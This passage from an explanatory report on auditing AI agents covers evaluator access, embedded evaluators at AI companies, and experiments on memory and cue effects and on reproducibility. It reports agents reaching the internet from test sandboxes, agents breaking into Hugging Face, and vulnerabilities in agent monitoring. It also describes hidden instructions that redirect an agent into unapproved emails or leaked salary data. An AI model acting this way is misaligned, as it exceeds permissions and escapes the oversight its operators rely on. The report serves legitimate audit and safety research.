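They add that employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. That is fair, but an employee usually works for one developer at a time, while an evaluator might visit several in a year. Companies fear that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts and cool-off periods, which closely resemble the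 safeguards Casper and colleagues proposed.

The reply to concerns about cost is less complete. A developer that hands over its fine-tuning code and settings can save auditors weeks or months of experimentation, but it still has to prepare a secure environment and take engineers off other work to answer questions.

Agents bring a further security problem, because the system under test can do damage. OpenAI has described incidents in which its models reached the internet from test environments run by external testers. The UK AI Security Institute had allowed internet access to make its tests realistic, while the testing company Irregular had meant to block it but misconfigured the environment. Safeguards for an agent audit therefore have to contain the agent as well as protect the developer's secrets.

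### What else the auditor of an agent needs

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) states that many earlier evaluations prompted a model as if it were a chatbot answering a user. Evaluators of agents now get somewhat more access. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the nonprofit METR (2026) received the final model, a version without some of its safeguards, the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness. Such a guide helps an evaluator build a similar harness but does not show the harness that a particular employer runs.

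The term "black-box" also becomes ambiguous. It could mean sending text to the model, or giving a task to the whole agent with its tools and memory attached, and these can produce very different results. Casper and colleagues' outside-the-box category has room for code and deployment details, but it was too broad a category to tell an agent's auditor what to ask for. For the hiring agent, the request might include:

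- the harness, with its standing instructions, approval rules and stopping rule
- the tool definitions, which tell the model what each tool does, and the credentials behind them
- the memory contents, such as last month's note about retail experience
- a test environment, with invented candidates and a mailbox that cannot reach real people
- production trajectories, from runs with actual candidates
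- records at other firms, such as the results the CV bank sent or the mail provider's proof of delivery

Production trajectories and outside records provide evidence of how the agent operates, and inspecting the system itself cannot replace them. How much of this an auditor needs depends on the question the audit is trying to answer.

### The least access for three questions

To test whether a hiring agent discriminates, the auditor needs permission to run it as deployed, with its usual instructions, tools and memory, on a candidate database that the auditor controls. The auditor can then repeat the matched-CV test from the older studies of employers, without access to the agent's weights or source code. The test environment should include a copy of the CV bank, because the agent may search there first and planting invented profiles in the real one could break its terms of use.

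Such a test shows whether the agent treats matched candidates differently. To find out whether it has disadvantaged real people, the auditor also needs counts from the live system at every step, information about candidates' groups, and an outside estimate of who was qualified.

To prove that an agent exceeded its permissions, the auditor needs the written list of permissions and the tool calls the agent made in production. A single call can be enough, such as the unapproved email to someone who had never applied. If the stored calls might be incomplete, the mail provider's records can confirm what the agent sent.

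Without running the model, an auditor can learn what the agent could do by checking whether its credentials open the salary folder. It is much harder to show that the agent will stay within its permissions. Tests in a realistic environment help, and so does white-box access, which includes the model's gradients and so makes it easier to search for hidden text that would redirect the agent. Neither can rule out a violation in untested conditions.

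**Who caused a given loss?** Suppose the agent emails a file of applicants' current salaries to an outside recruiter, and the employer has to pay compensation. Several things might have gone wrong, perhaps at once:

| Possible cause | Evidence needed | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| The employer gave the agent access to the salary file | Credentials in force that day | Deployer |
| A web page contained a hidden instruction | The page as the agent received it | Deployer, if the harness saved it |
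| The email tool filled in the wrong address | The tool call and the delivery record | Deployer and tool provider |
| A new model version followed instructions less reliably | The version used and its release records | Developer |

To answer this question, an auditor needs access to at least the trajectory of that run, the configuration in use at the time, and the matching records from the tool provider and developer.

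An auditor with full access to a model's weights may still be unable to tell whether an agent sent a file because of a hidden instruction on a web page, since the weights are the same whether or not the page contained one. The weights might show that the model would send the file if it read such an instruction, but not that it read one at the time. Running the agent again will not settle the question either, because the page may have changed and the model may act differently.

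Once the auditor has the trajectory, they can learn much more from ordinary queries to the same model version, because they can replay the model's input at the critical step with and without the suspicious text. If the model sends the file in 40 of 100 replays with the text and in none of 100 without it, the text very probably contributed. The employer may still share responsibility for giving a scheduling agent access to salaries. How blame is divided depends on contracts and legal duties, which the auditor cannot learn from technical access to the system.

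### Evidence at several companies

In the salary example, each company could hold a record that is accurate but misleading. The developer can show that the model processed a request normally, and the mail provider can show that it delivered the message to the address it received. Finding out where the wrong address came from requires both records and the employer's trajectory.

The practical remedy is to agree on access before anything goes wrong. An employer can contractually require its suppliers to preserve records after an incident, show them to an auditor, and impose the same duties on their own suppliers. A small employer may have little power to insist on this. Casper and colleagues suggest EU liability rules as another way to get evidence, but the European Commission has since withdrawn one of the proposals they cite, the AI Liability Directive. The revised Product Liability Directive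 lets courts order a defendant to disclose evidence, but it covers harms to individuals, such as injury and damaged property. It would not help an employer with a commercial loss or a candidate whose only complaint is discrimination.

### Private information in stored trajectories

The hiring agent's trajectories contain CVs, emails and remarks about people's availability. Some of the people mentioned never applied for the job and do not know that an agent read about them. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must have a legal basis for using personal data and use only what its purpose requires, so an auditor cannot copy every trajectory just in case it proves useful.

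Removing personal details can destroy evidence the auditor needs. If the employer deletes names before handing over the trajectories, the auditor can no longer check whether the agent reacted to them. Where the law allows, the employer could replace each name with a code and a group label. But the free text of a CV may still identify someone through a career break or a rare qualification. Deleting the career break could also remove evidence, since the agent may have marked the candidate down for it.

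Casper and colleagues' idea of a mock model suggests a partial solution. The auditor could write the analysis using invented trajectories, and the employer could run it on the real ones and return only the counts. The auditor would then have to trust that the employer had included every run. Omissions would be easier to detect if the auditor chose a random sample of the originals and read it on the employer's premises.

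Privacy rules can also leave auditors with too little evidence. Some business contracts require a model's developer to delete inputs and outputs as soon as it has processed them. This protects the candidates, but it may leave the only copy with the employer, which is one of the parties under investigation.

### Researchers without permission

Uninvited researchers usually get black-box access at best, and they take a legal risk by using it. Sandvig and colleagues worried in 2014 about the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and Christian Sandvig later joined a lawsuit over it. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court held that merely breaking a website's terms of service is not a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people who are allowed to use part of a computer system do not violate the Act by using it for a forbidden purpose.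 In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research.

The danger of prosecution has therefore fallen, but a company can still sue for breach of contract or close a researcher's account. Research on agents may also go further than sending matched applications. To test whether hidden text can redirect the hiring agent, an outside researcher would have to hide an instruction in a CV. If the test succeeded, the agent might send the researcher real candidates' data. A prosecutor could reasonably see that as an attack, whatever the researcher intended.

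*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend their accounts for such research. Independent parties would help to decide who qualifies or to review suspensions.

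These commitments would suit research on a single company's chatbot better than research on agents, because a developer can waive its own claims but not those of the employer, the CV bank or a person whose data the test exposes. A researcher testing the hiring agent would need a promise from each company, and even then would have to avoid real personal data. An isolated copy of the agent would be safer, but the researcher would again need someone's cooperation to get one.

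### Embedded evaluators: the terms of autumn 2026

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company, with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for them. Outsiders have usually tested a model's final version shortly before release, but serious risks may arise earlier, while the company uses the model internally. The risks also depend on the company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every use. Testing a finished model would not have prevented the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

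In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Anthropic had also promised access comparable to an employee's, and named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The table lists the companies' promises. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training, and reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results.

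| Evaluator | Promised access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Relevant code and datasets, reinforcement learning results with reasoning and rewards, queries to checkpoints | Agreed models, periods and claims; staff whom OpenAI authorises |
| METR, at OpenAI | Checkpoints, trajectories and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; scope of a second assessment still unsettled |
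| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models with raw chain of thought, selected alignment evaluations, many transcripts, safety documentation | Six weeks; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Model internals during training, through its own interpretability tools | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Observation of training, conversations with staff, examination of how Anthropic builds and deploys models | Standards for access and reporting still unsettled |

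OpenAI mostly offers what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, along with queries to models that the public cannot use. Goodfire's arrangement comes closest to white-box access, but thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the arrangement's terms as the vaguest of the four. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

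The agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo, its evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

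The limits on staff matter for an audit because employees can point evaluators to problems the evaluators would not otherwise know to look for. OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, it agreed not to conceal data merely because they are unfavourable, but an outsider may find it hard to tell whether information was withheld for that reason or a permitted one.

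Less is public about Anthropic's arrangement. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work and that Anthropic will fund it directly. On paper, the access is broader than in any of OpenAI's four agreements, but Anthropic has yet to settle the details that would show how broad it is in practice. Access at this level has a precedent, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists employee-level access for Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, apparently at Anthropic.

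### Promised access and access in use

The November agreements were promises about future work. Transluce's staff were due to start in early December, while Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months. The access outsiders had already used at OpenAI was much shorter or narrower.

After the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit first got two days on site, and later visits brought the total to six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Permission to see records is therefore of limited use without time to read them, and Casper and colleagues' four kinds of access do not include time.

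METR and Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents between 21 July and 11 August 2026. CNA reports that each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. The researchers were accompanied by OpenAI employees and worked on company devices that never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities, which is some evidence that even limited inside access can be useful. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

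The terms for publishing evidence have improved in one respect. METR (2026) could describe the general scope and terms of its work in its report on the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. In the monitoring review, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo and Transluce may now explain how redactions affect their conclusions, and Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI approved or declined. Transluce still cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something.

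## Testing what changes an agent's behaviour

An auditor with access to the hiring agent and a copy of its environment can change one part of the agent, keep the rest the same and see whether it behaves differently. This works like the matched-CV test, but the auditor can also vary, for example, a note in the agent's memory, the wording of a tool description or a line in the standing instructions.

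### From matched CVs to matched runs

The older test needs little alteration to work on a language model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models with 24,024 paired postings each, and found that the direction of hiring bias had reversed across model generations. But a model that screens CVs judges only what someone puts in front of it. The hiring agent also decides whom to look for, and its memory contains last month's note about retail experience. To find out whether the note matters, the auditor could do the following:

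1. Fix the task, the model version, the instructions, the tools and the candidate database.
2. Run the agent once with the note in memory and once without it.
3. Repeat the pair many times, because the agent can act differently even when nothing has changed.
4. Compare the outcomes, such as the share of interviews that went to people with a retail background.
5. Compare the trajectories to see where the runs diverge: in the search query, in the CVs the agent opened, or only in the final shortlist.

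If the outcomes differ by more than chance would produce, the note is the likely cause. The tests on employers had no equivalent of the last step, since researchers who sent out CVs saw only who got a reply.

Some tests of "agents" don't let the model use tools or memory. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models invented profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage, varying only a name that signals race and gender. Its four main conditions increase in apparent agency, from an immediate decision to a chance to request more information. But as the paper states, each condition is a single call to the model with a different instruction, and no tool ever runs. In the four hiring comparisons where names had a detectable effect, names typical of white men scored lowest, by a small margin. These results are informative about the models, but not about what happens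 when a model searches, reads and remembers.

### Why a score for the whole agent is not enough

Suppose an employer tests two recruitment agents on the same benchmark, a standard set of scored tasks. The first agent sends an unapproved email in 4% of runs and the second in 12%. The agents have different models and harnesses, so the employer can tell which agent did better but not why.

Finding the cause requires running each model in the other agent's harness. If the first model's rate rises to 12% and the second model's falls to 4%, the harness accounts for the gap. If each model keeps its original rate, the models account for it. A high rate in only one of the four combinations of model and harness would mean that the model and harness interact.

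A real agent has more than two components, and Hagar (2026) points out in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* that developers, publishers and users can all influence it through different ones. Hagar also notes that harness designers have little evidence about which of their choices matter. Benchmarks work best where there is a right answer. There is no agreed answer to which newspaper an agent should cite, but an auditor can still measure whether changing the agent's memory changes its choice.

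### TRACE, a harness built for experiments

Hagar's framework, TRACE (Transparent Research on Agent Contexts and Environments), is an open-source software package built on Pi. Pi is an open-source harness with a short system prompt and a few basic tools for handling files and running commands. Researchers can inspect everything Pi puts into a model's input, and they can use the same harness with models from different companies. Pi normally loads instruction files and add-ons from the computer it runs on, but TRACE switches this off so that a researcher's own settings cannot affect the experiment.

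The researcher writes a baseline configuration and a list of conditions, each of which changes part of the baseline. TRACE can run the trials in random order, so an unannounced model update during the study is less likely to affect one condition more than another.

**Fixture tools** return results the researcher prepared in advance. The agent calls the search tool as usual, but it gets the same list every time. This separates the search engine's choice of sources from the model's choice among them. In the hiring example, a fixture could return the same 60 CVs whether or not the note about retail experience was included, so any difference in the shortlist would have to arise after the search.

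TRACE divides memory into four stages that a researcher can vary separately:

- Contents are the stored records themselves, such as the note about retail experience.
- Retrieval is the selection of records for a particular turn.
- Representation is the way the harness turns the selected records into text.
- Delivery is the route by which that text reaches the model: the system prompt, a hidden message before the user's question, a memory tool, or a file in the workspace.

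The division is useful because a note can fail to affect a run for different reasons. The harness may never have retrieved it, or the model may have received it but not used it.

Each run uses a fresh temporary workspace. A logging extension that the agent cannot see saves the full input before each model call, the request sent to the model's provider, every tool definition and tool call, each memory's path through the system, and any changes to files. With these logs, the researcher can check whether a note reached the model rather than infer it from the answer.

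### What a remembered fact did to election answers

Hagar used TRACE to test whether memories about a user change the sources that agents cite on the 2026 US midterm elections. The study covered six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, and five questions, including whether fraud was likely to play a role and which party would win the Senate. For each question, the search tool returned ten preselected articles, with three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers and one that advanced a false claim or conspiracy theory. The agents could open saved copies of the pages.

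There were ten memory conditions. One had no memory, and each of the others had a single short memory: that the user was a Republican, was a Democrat, worked as a college professor, worked as a real estate broker, liked a named left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning publisher, distrusted the mainstream media, or kept a houseplant. The agents received no instructions about how to use these facts. With ten repetitions, the total was

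6 models × 10 conditions × 5 questions × 10 repetitions = 3,000 trials.

The order of the articles changed between repetitions but not between conditions. Each answer given with a memory was therefore matched with one given without a memory, by the same model, to the same question, with the same articles in the same order.

Hagar recorded whether the preferred publisher was among the first three articles cited, and whether the answer cited the false or conspiratorial article anywhere. The political lean of the first three citations was

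partisan balance = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) ÷ articles cited.

Two left-leaning articles and one right-leaning article give (1 − 2) ÷ 3 = −0.33. Replacing one of the left-leaning articles with a right-leaning one raises the balance by 0.67. The main results, averaged over the six models, were:

| Memory about the user | What changed | Change from no memory | 95% interval |
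|---|---|---|---|
| Likes a left-leaning publisher | Publisher in first three citations | +33.0 points | 28.7 to 37.7 |
| Likes a centrist publisher | Publisher in first three citations | +32.7 points | 28.0 to 37.3 |
| Likes a right-leaning publisher | Publisher in first three citations | +39.0 points | 34.3 to 43.7 |
| Is a Republican | Partisan balance | +0.125 | 0.081 to 0.166 |
| Is a Democrat | Partisan balance | −0.035 | −0.072 to 0.002 |
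| Distrusts the media | Partisan balance | +0.123 | 0.085 to 0.161 |
| Distrusts the media | False or conspiratorial article cited | +6.3 points | 2.7 to 10.0 |

The publisher memories had the largest effects. The Claude models cited about seven of the ten articles even without a memory, so adding one mostly moved the preferred publisher up the list. The GPT models cited only about three, so the memory often added a preferred publisher that they would otherwise have left out. With a right-leaning publisher in memory, its share of appearances in the first three rose from 24% to 78% for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Whether this is a fault depends on the audit's criteria. A reader who likes Reuters may be glad to see it first, but a manager's stored preference for retail experience is a poor reason to reject an accountant.

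The Republican memory shifted citations by the equivalent of replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in about every five answers. The Democrat memory had no significant effect compared with no memory, but it may have had a small one, since it detectably shifted citations to the left compared with the houseplant memory (−0.052, with an interval from −0.087 to −0.018). All six models already leaned left without a memory, so there may have been less room for a further shift. Neither occupation had a significant effect.

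The average increase for misinformation, 6.3 points, is the least representative number in the table. Under the media-distrust memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the false or conspiratorial articles in 54% of answers, up from 24%. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 6% to 20%, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 26% to 20%. The three OpenAI models never cited these articles. Opus accounts for 5 of the 6.3 points, and the average change among the other five models is 1.6 points.

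The measure also counts citations that criticise the article. The media-distrust memory included a second sentence describing the user as developing a theory about problems with the integrity of the election, so the study cannot separate the effect of distrust from that of an interest in election fraud.

### The placebo and the randomisation test

The houseplant memory is a placebo that tests whether extra text changes an answer regardless of its subject. Averaged over the models, it had no detectable effect on any of the five outcomes. For example, citations of the false or conspiratorial articles changed by 0.0 points (interval −3.0 to 3.0). When Hagar compared the other memories with the houseplant memory rather than with no memory, the publisher effects were still 35 to 37 points and the misinformation effect was still 6.3 points.

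Results for individual models were less clear. The placebo memory about a houseplant moved Opus 5.5's citations rightward by 0.133, more than the Republican memory (0.073) and nearly as much as the media-distrust memory (0.173). This is probably noise, because with six models and five outcomes, one or two placebo results should look significant by chance. But it's also a reason to doubt the media-distrust result, even though it narrowly passed its significance test.

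The paired randomisation test checks whether a memory made a difference. If it made none, either answer in a matched pair could equally well have carried the label "memory". A computer swaps the labels at random within the pairs, recalculates the average difference and repeats this 100,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

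Suppose that in ten pairs of answers, the preferred publisher appears in only one of the two answers, and in nine of those pairs it is the answer with the memory. Random swapping would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Hagar also applied Holm's correction to the seven main comparisons, which makes the test stricter because a study with many comparisons is more likely to find a difference by chance.

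### A research harness or the live product

Hagar concedes that TRACE gives up some realism in exchange for control. It does not reproduce Claude Code or any other commercial product, and its findings may not hold in those products. This is a serious limitation because OpenAI reported a gap between its research setting and a production harness.

Testing the live product avoids this problem but makes causes harder to identify. Users may be able to edit a product's memories, but an outside researcher usually cannot see which ones the harness retrieved or how it worded them. Search results and the model can also change between runs. If paired accounts get different answers, the difference could therefore have causes other than the memory.

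An auditor who has the employer's cooperation can keep the employer's own harness, instructions and model, and replace only the candidate search and the mailbox with fixtures. This provides much of the control of a research harness and much of the realism of testing the product. An outsider could use a research harness to identify components that may affect the agent's behaviour, then look for the same effects in the product with cruder tests.

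Auditors can also control the web pages instead of the harness. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces ABxLab, software that alters a page after the website sends it and before the agent reads it. For example, it can add "This product is a best seller!" to one of two product pages and leave everything else unchanged. In the experiments, the agent browsed a test shop for up to ten actions and put one product in the cart. Over more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, prices, ratings, added sentences and the order of the pages shifted choices, in some cases by 90 percentage points or more. The same kinds of change moved the choices of 30 human participants by 4 to 9.9 points. In the main trials, the agents had no information about what the user wanted, so they had little besides these cues to base their choices on.

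### A second experiment: AI shoppers

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) varied several features at once instead of one at a time. Agents looked at a mock shop with eight products and chose one. The test software, ACES, randomised the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, each made between 3,756 and 3,953 choices, from which a statistical model estimated a weight, β, for each feature. If an agent would choose a product with probability p, a feature with weight β changes that probability to

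p × e^β ÷ (1 − p + p × e^β).

For Claude Sonnet 4, the shop's "Overall Pick" badge had a weight of 1.06. A product with a 10% chance therefore rose to 0.289 ÷ 1.189, or 24.3%. The same calculation gives these results for all three models:

| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
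| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

With position held equal through randomisation, a sponsored tag slightly reduced a product's chance of being chosen. Sales counts alone from a real shop might suggest that agents favour sponsored products, because those products usually get better positions.

Position also had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was second or third in the top row. Position effects persisted when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page, so the visual layout was not the only cause. They also largely persisted when the prompt told the agents to ignore position, so that instruction is unlikely to be an adequate remedy.

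Varying all the features at once is efficient because each choice provides evidence about every one of them. However, the formula assumes a badge has the same weight whatever the product's price or position. Choosing from one page is also a much shorter task than recruiting someone, so there are fewer steps at which a small change could grow.

### How component tests can mislead

Hagar's intervals come from resampling trials within the same five questions, so they reflect how much the results might vary if someone repeated those questions, but not if someone asked different ones. Dropping any one question did not overturn the publisher or Republican effects, but five questions are still a small sample of what people ask about an election.

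The memories were artificial too. Real ones accumulate over many conversations and may contradict one another, while the agents in this study received a sentence or two immediately before the question. A single fact placed there might have more influence than it would among a hundred others. But a preference repeated across many stored notes might have even more, so it isn't clear whether the study overestimates or underestimates the effect of real memories.

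Fixtures can also hide the effect an auditor is looking for. The search tool in the election study returned the same ten articles whatever the agent typed, so a memory that changed the agent's query could not change the search results. In the earlier recruitment example, the whole gap between groups A and B arose in the search, and a fixture like this would have hidden it. The auditor could instead freeze the candidate database and let the search work normally, so a different query still returns different people.

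Testing one component at a time misses effects that appear only when two are combined. Suppose the hiring agent contacts people without approval in 2% of runs. Neither a tight deadline nor a note that approvals are slow changes that rate alone, but the two together raise it to 30%. Testing each separately would find no effect from either. Testing every combination would reveal the effect, but the number of trials grows quickly. Four components with two settings each make 16 conditions, or 4,800 trials at the 300 per condition that Hagar used.

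Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found such an interaction in 7,000 shopping sessions with five models. Position affected the final choice mainly at lower reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. An auditor who tested only the high setting could miss a bias that affects people using the low setting.

An audit's result also depends on the measure it uses. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) had models choose between two matched products, one of which carried a sales message or other cue. At equal prices, the models chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time for each of six kinds of cue, so the cues looked equally strong. When the experimenters raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time, the premiums ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Averages can also mislead, because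 a model that always picks the first option will choose each product half the time if the order is balanced, and will look indifferent between them.

Finally, an auditor can compare a measured difference with the wrong measure of random variation. Morla and colleagues compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores among six groups of names with the gap between two repeated runs. The highest and lowest of six numbers are usually further apart than two numbers drawn at random, so even if names had no effect, the first gap would average about 2.25 times the second. In an early draft of their paper, they interpreted a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial discrimination.

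## Making test results reproducible

If a second auditor repeats the tests of the hiring agent, some of the numbers will differ from the first auditor's even if neither has made a mistake. Whether that matters depends on what the second auditor is trying to reproduce:

- Repeating a run exactly means getting the same tool calls in the same order. This would help in investigating a single event, such as the email to someone who had never applied.
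- Obtaining the same distribution means getting the same outcomes about equally often. Most audit findings are rates, so this is usually the relevant aim.
- Reaching the same conclusion in another setting means that the finding also holds for other vacancies, differently worded instructions or another employer's harness.

Suppose the first auditor finds unapproved emails in 30 of 300 runs and the second in 41 of 300. If the true rate was the same both times, a gap at least that large would arise about 16% of the time, so the second audit doesn't contradict the first. But both audits used accounting vacancies, so they provide little evidence about how the agent recruits nurses. An auditor can also reproduce a run exactly by replaying stored model outputs, but this doesn't show how often the agent would act that way again.

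### Why the same agent gives different results

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which should make tests easier to repeat.

Setting a model's temperature to zero does not make an agent's test results reproducible in practice. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature on 500 coding tasks, ten times each, for a total of 60,000 runs. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, and a temperature of zero did not reduce the variation. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview also solved fewer tasks at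 zero (20.4%) than at its recommended temperature (31.4%). An auditor who sets the temperature to zero may therefore get results that don't reflect how the agent performs in normal use.

The variation that remains at temperature zero comes partly from rounding. If a computer keeps three significant figures, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order in which a server adds numbers can depend on how many other requests it is handling, and when two tokens are almost tied, rounding can determine which one the model picks. Bjarnason and colleagues take this explanation from earlier work, but they show how a small difference grows. In two runs of one task at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. It then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model looked in a single file and put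 its change in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

The model may also change during the audit. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) carried out 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. They found that some providers replace a model's weights without giving notice or changing its name, and that intermediary services may offer differently compressed copies under one name. An auditor can randomise the order of the runs, as in Hagar's TRACE, and also run a few reference tasks at the start and end of the audit to check whether the results have shifted.

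Websites also change and sometimes fail to load. On three of the benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents had encountered an obstacle in the test set-up, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Some of an agent's apparent unreliability may therefore come from the auditor's test set-up.

Memory can link runs that are supposed to be separate. If the hiring agent saves a note that a CV bank gave a quick result, the next run starts under different conditions. Bookings left in the calendar have the same effect. The auditor should reset both before each run, but the employer never resets its agent. Testing the agent with copies of its memory from several different months would show how much the accumulated memory affects its results.

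Finally, the agent may interact with other agents, such as an applicant's AI assistant that answers its emails. Jenkins and colleagues warn that agents behave differently when chained together than when tested alone. Replacing the other agents with scripted replies makes the test repeatable but removes that interaction.

| Source of variation | What the auditor can fix | What the auditor can record | What the auditor can only estimate |
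|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Temperature, and the random seed where the provider offers one | Settings and complete outputs | The spread of outcomes over repeated runs |
| Rounding on the server | Hardware and number of simultaneous requests, if the auditor hosts the model | Hardware and serving software, where known | Variation on a provider's servers |
| Silent model updates | A dated version, or a private copy of open weights | Name requested, name returned and time of each call | Changes the provider made without changing the name |
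| Changing websites | Saved copies of pages | Each page as the agent received it | The effect of next month's pages |
| Memory from earlier runs | The same starting state for every run | Contents before and after each run | The effect of memories that build up in use |
| Other agents | Scripted replies | Messages exchanged | How other people's agents will respond |

### How errors add up

Suppose the hiring agent makes an error in 0.5% of its steps and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in a run of 100 steps is

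1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 0.39.

Agents can recover from errors, so a run that contains one may still succeed. Kapoor and colleagues found that, on two benchmarks, agents almost never finished a run without a failed tool call, even when they solved the task. Errors may also cluster, since a single misread CV can cause several. For the same average error rate, clustered errors affect fewer runs, with more errors in each.

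If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, independently on each run, it has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding in eight runs out of eight. But an agent could average 90% by always succeeding on nine of ten equally common kinds of vacancy and always failing on the tenth. If that agent is run eight times on one randomly chosen vacancy, it has a 90% chance of succeeding every time. The average success rate doesn't distinguish these two agents, although an employer could easily work around the second one's weakness.

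Researchers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) advises choosing between them based on what a failure would mean in use. Pass@k suits a programmer who can discard bad attempts, while pass^k is more relevant to hiring, because the agent's first attempt already affects the candidate.

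An agent may solve many more tasks at least once than it solves every time. *ORAgentBench* (2026) includes three complete runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the Claude Code harness on operations research problems, such as planning and scheduling. Of the 34 hard tasks, the agent solved 11 at least once but only one in all three runs. Of the 32 easy tasks, it solved 18 at least once and seven in all three. Three runs are too few to estimate any one task's success rate well, but they do show that a single success is weak evidence of reliability. Reporting only the best run can mislead in the same way. On one *SaaS-Bench* (2026) task, two models each reached a best score of 0.80, but one of them could not do so consistently.

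Adding a second agent as a checker may help less than an auditor would expect from multiplying the two agents' failure rates. If two checkers each miss 10% of improper emails independently, 1% will get past both, but if they always miss the same emails, 10% will. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so an auditor shouldn't multiply their failure rates without testing them as a pair.

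### How many runs an audit needs

If the agent breaks a rule with probability p on each run, the chance of no violations in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n. Sixty runs without a violation are therefore compatible with a violation rate of up to about 5%, and lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000.

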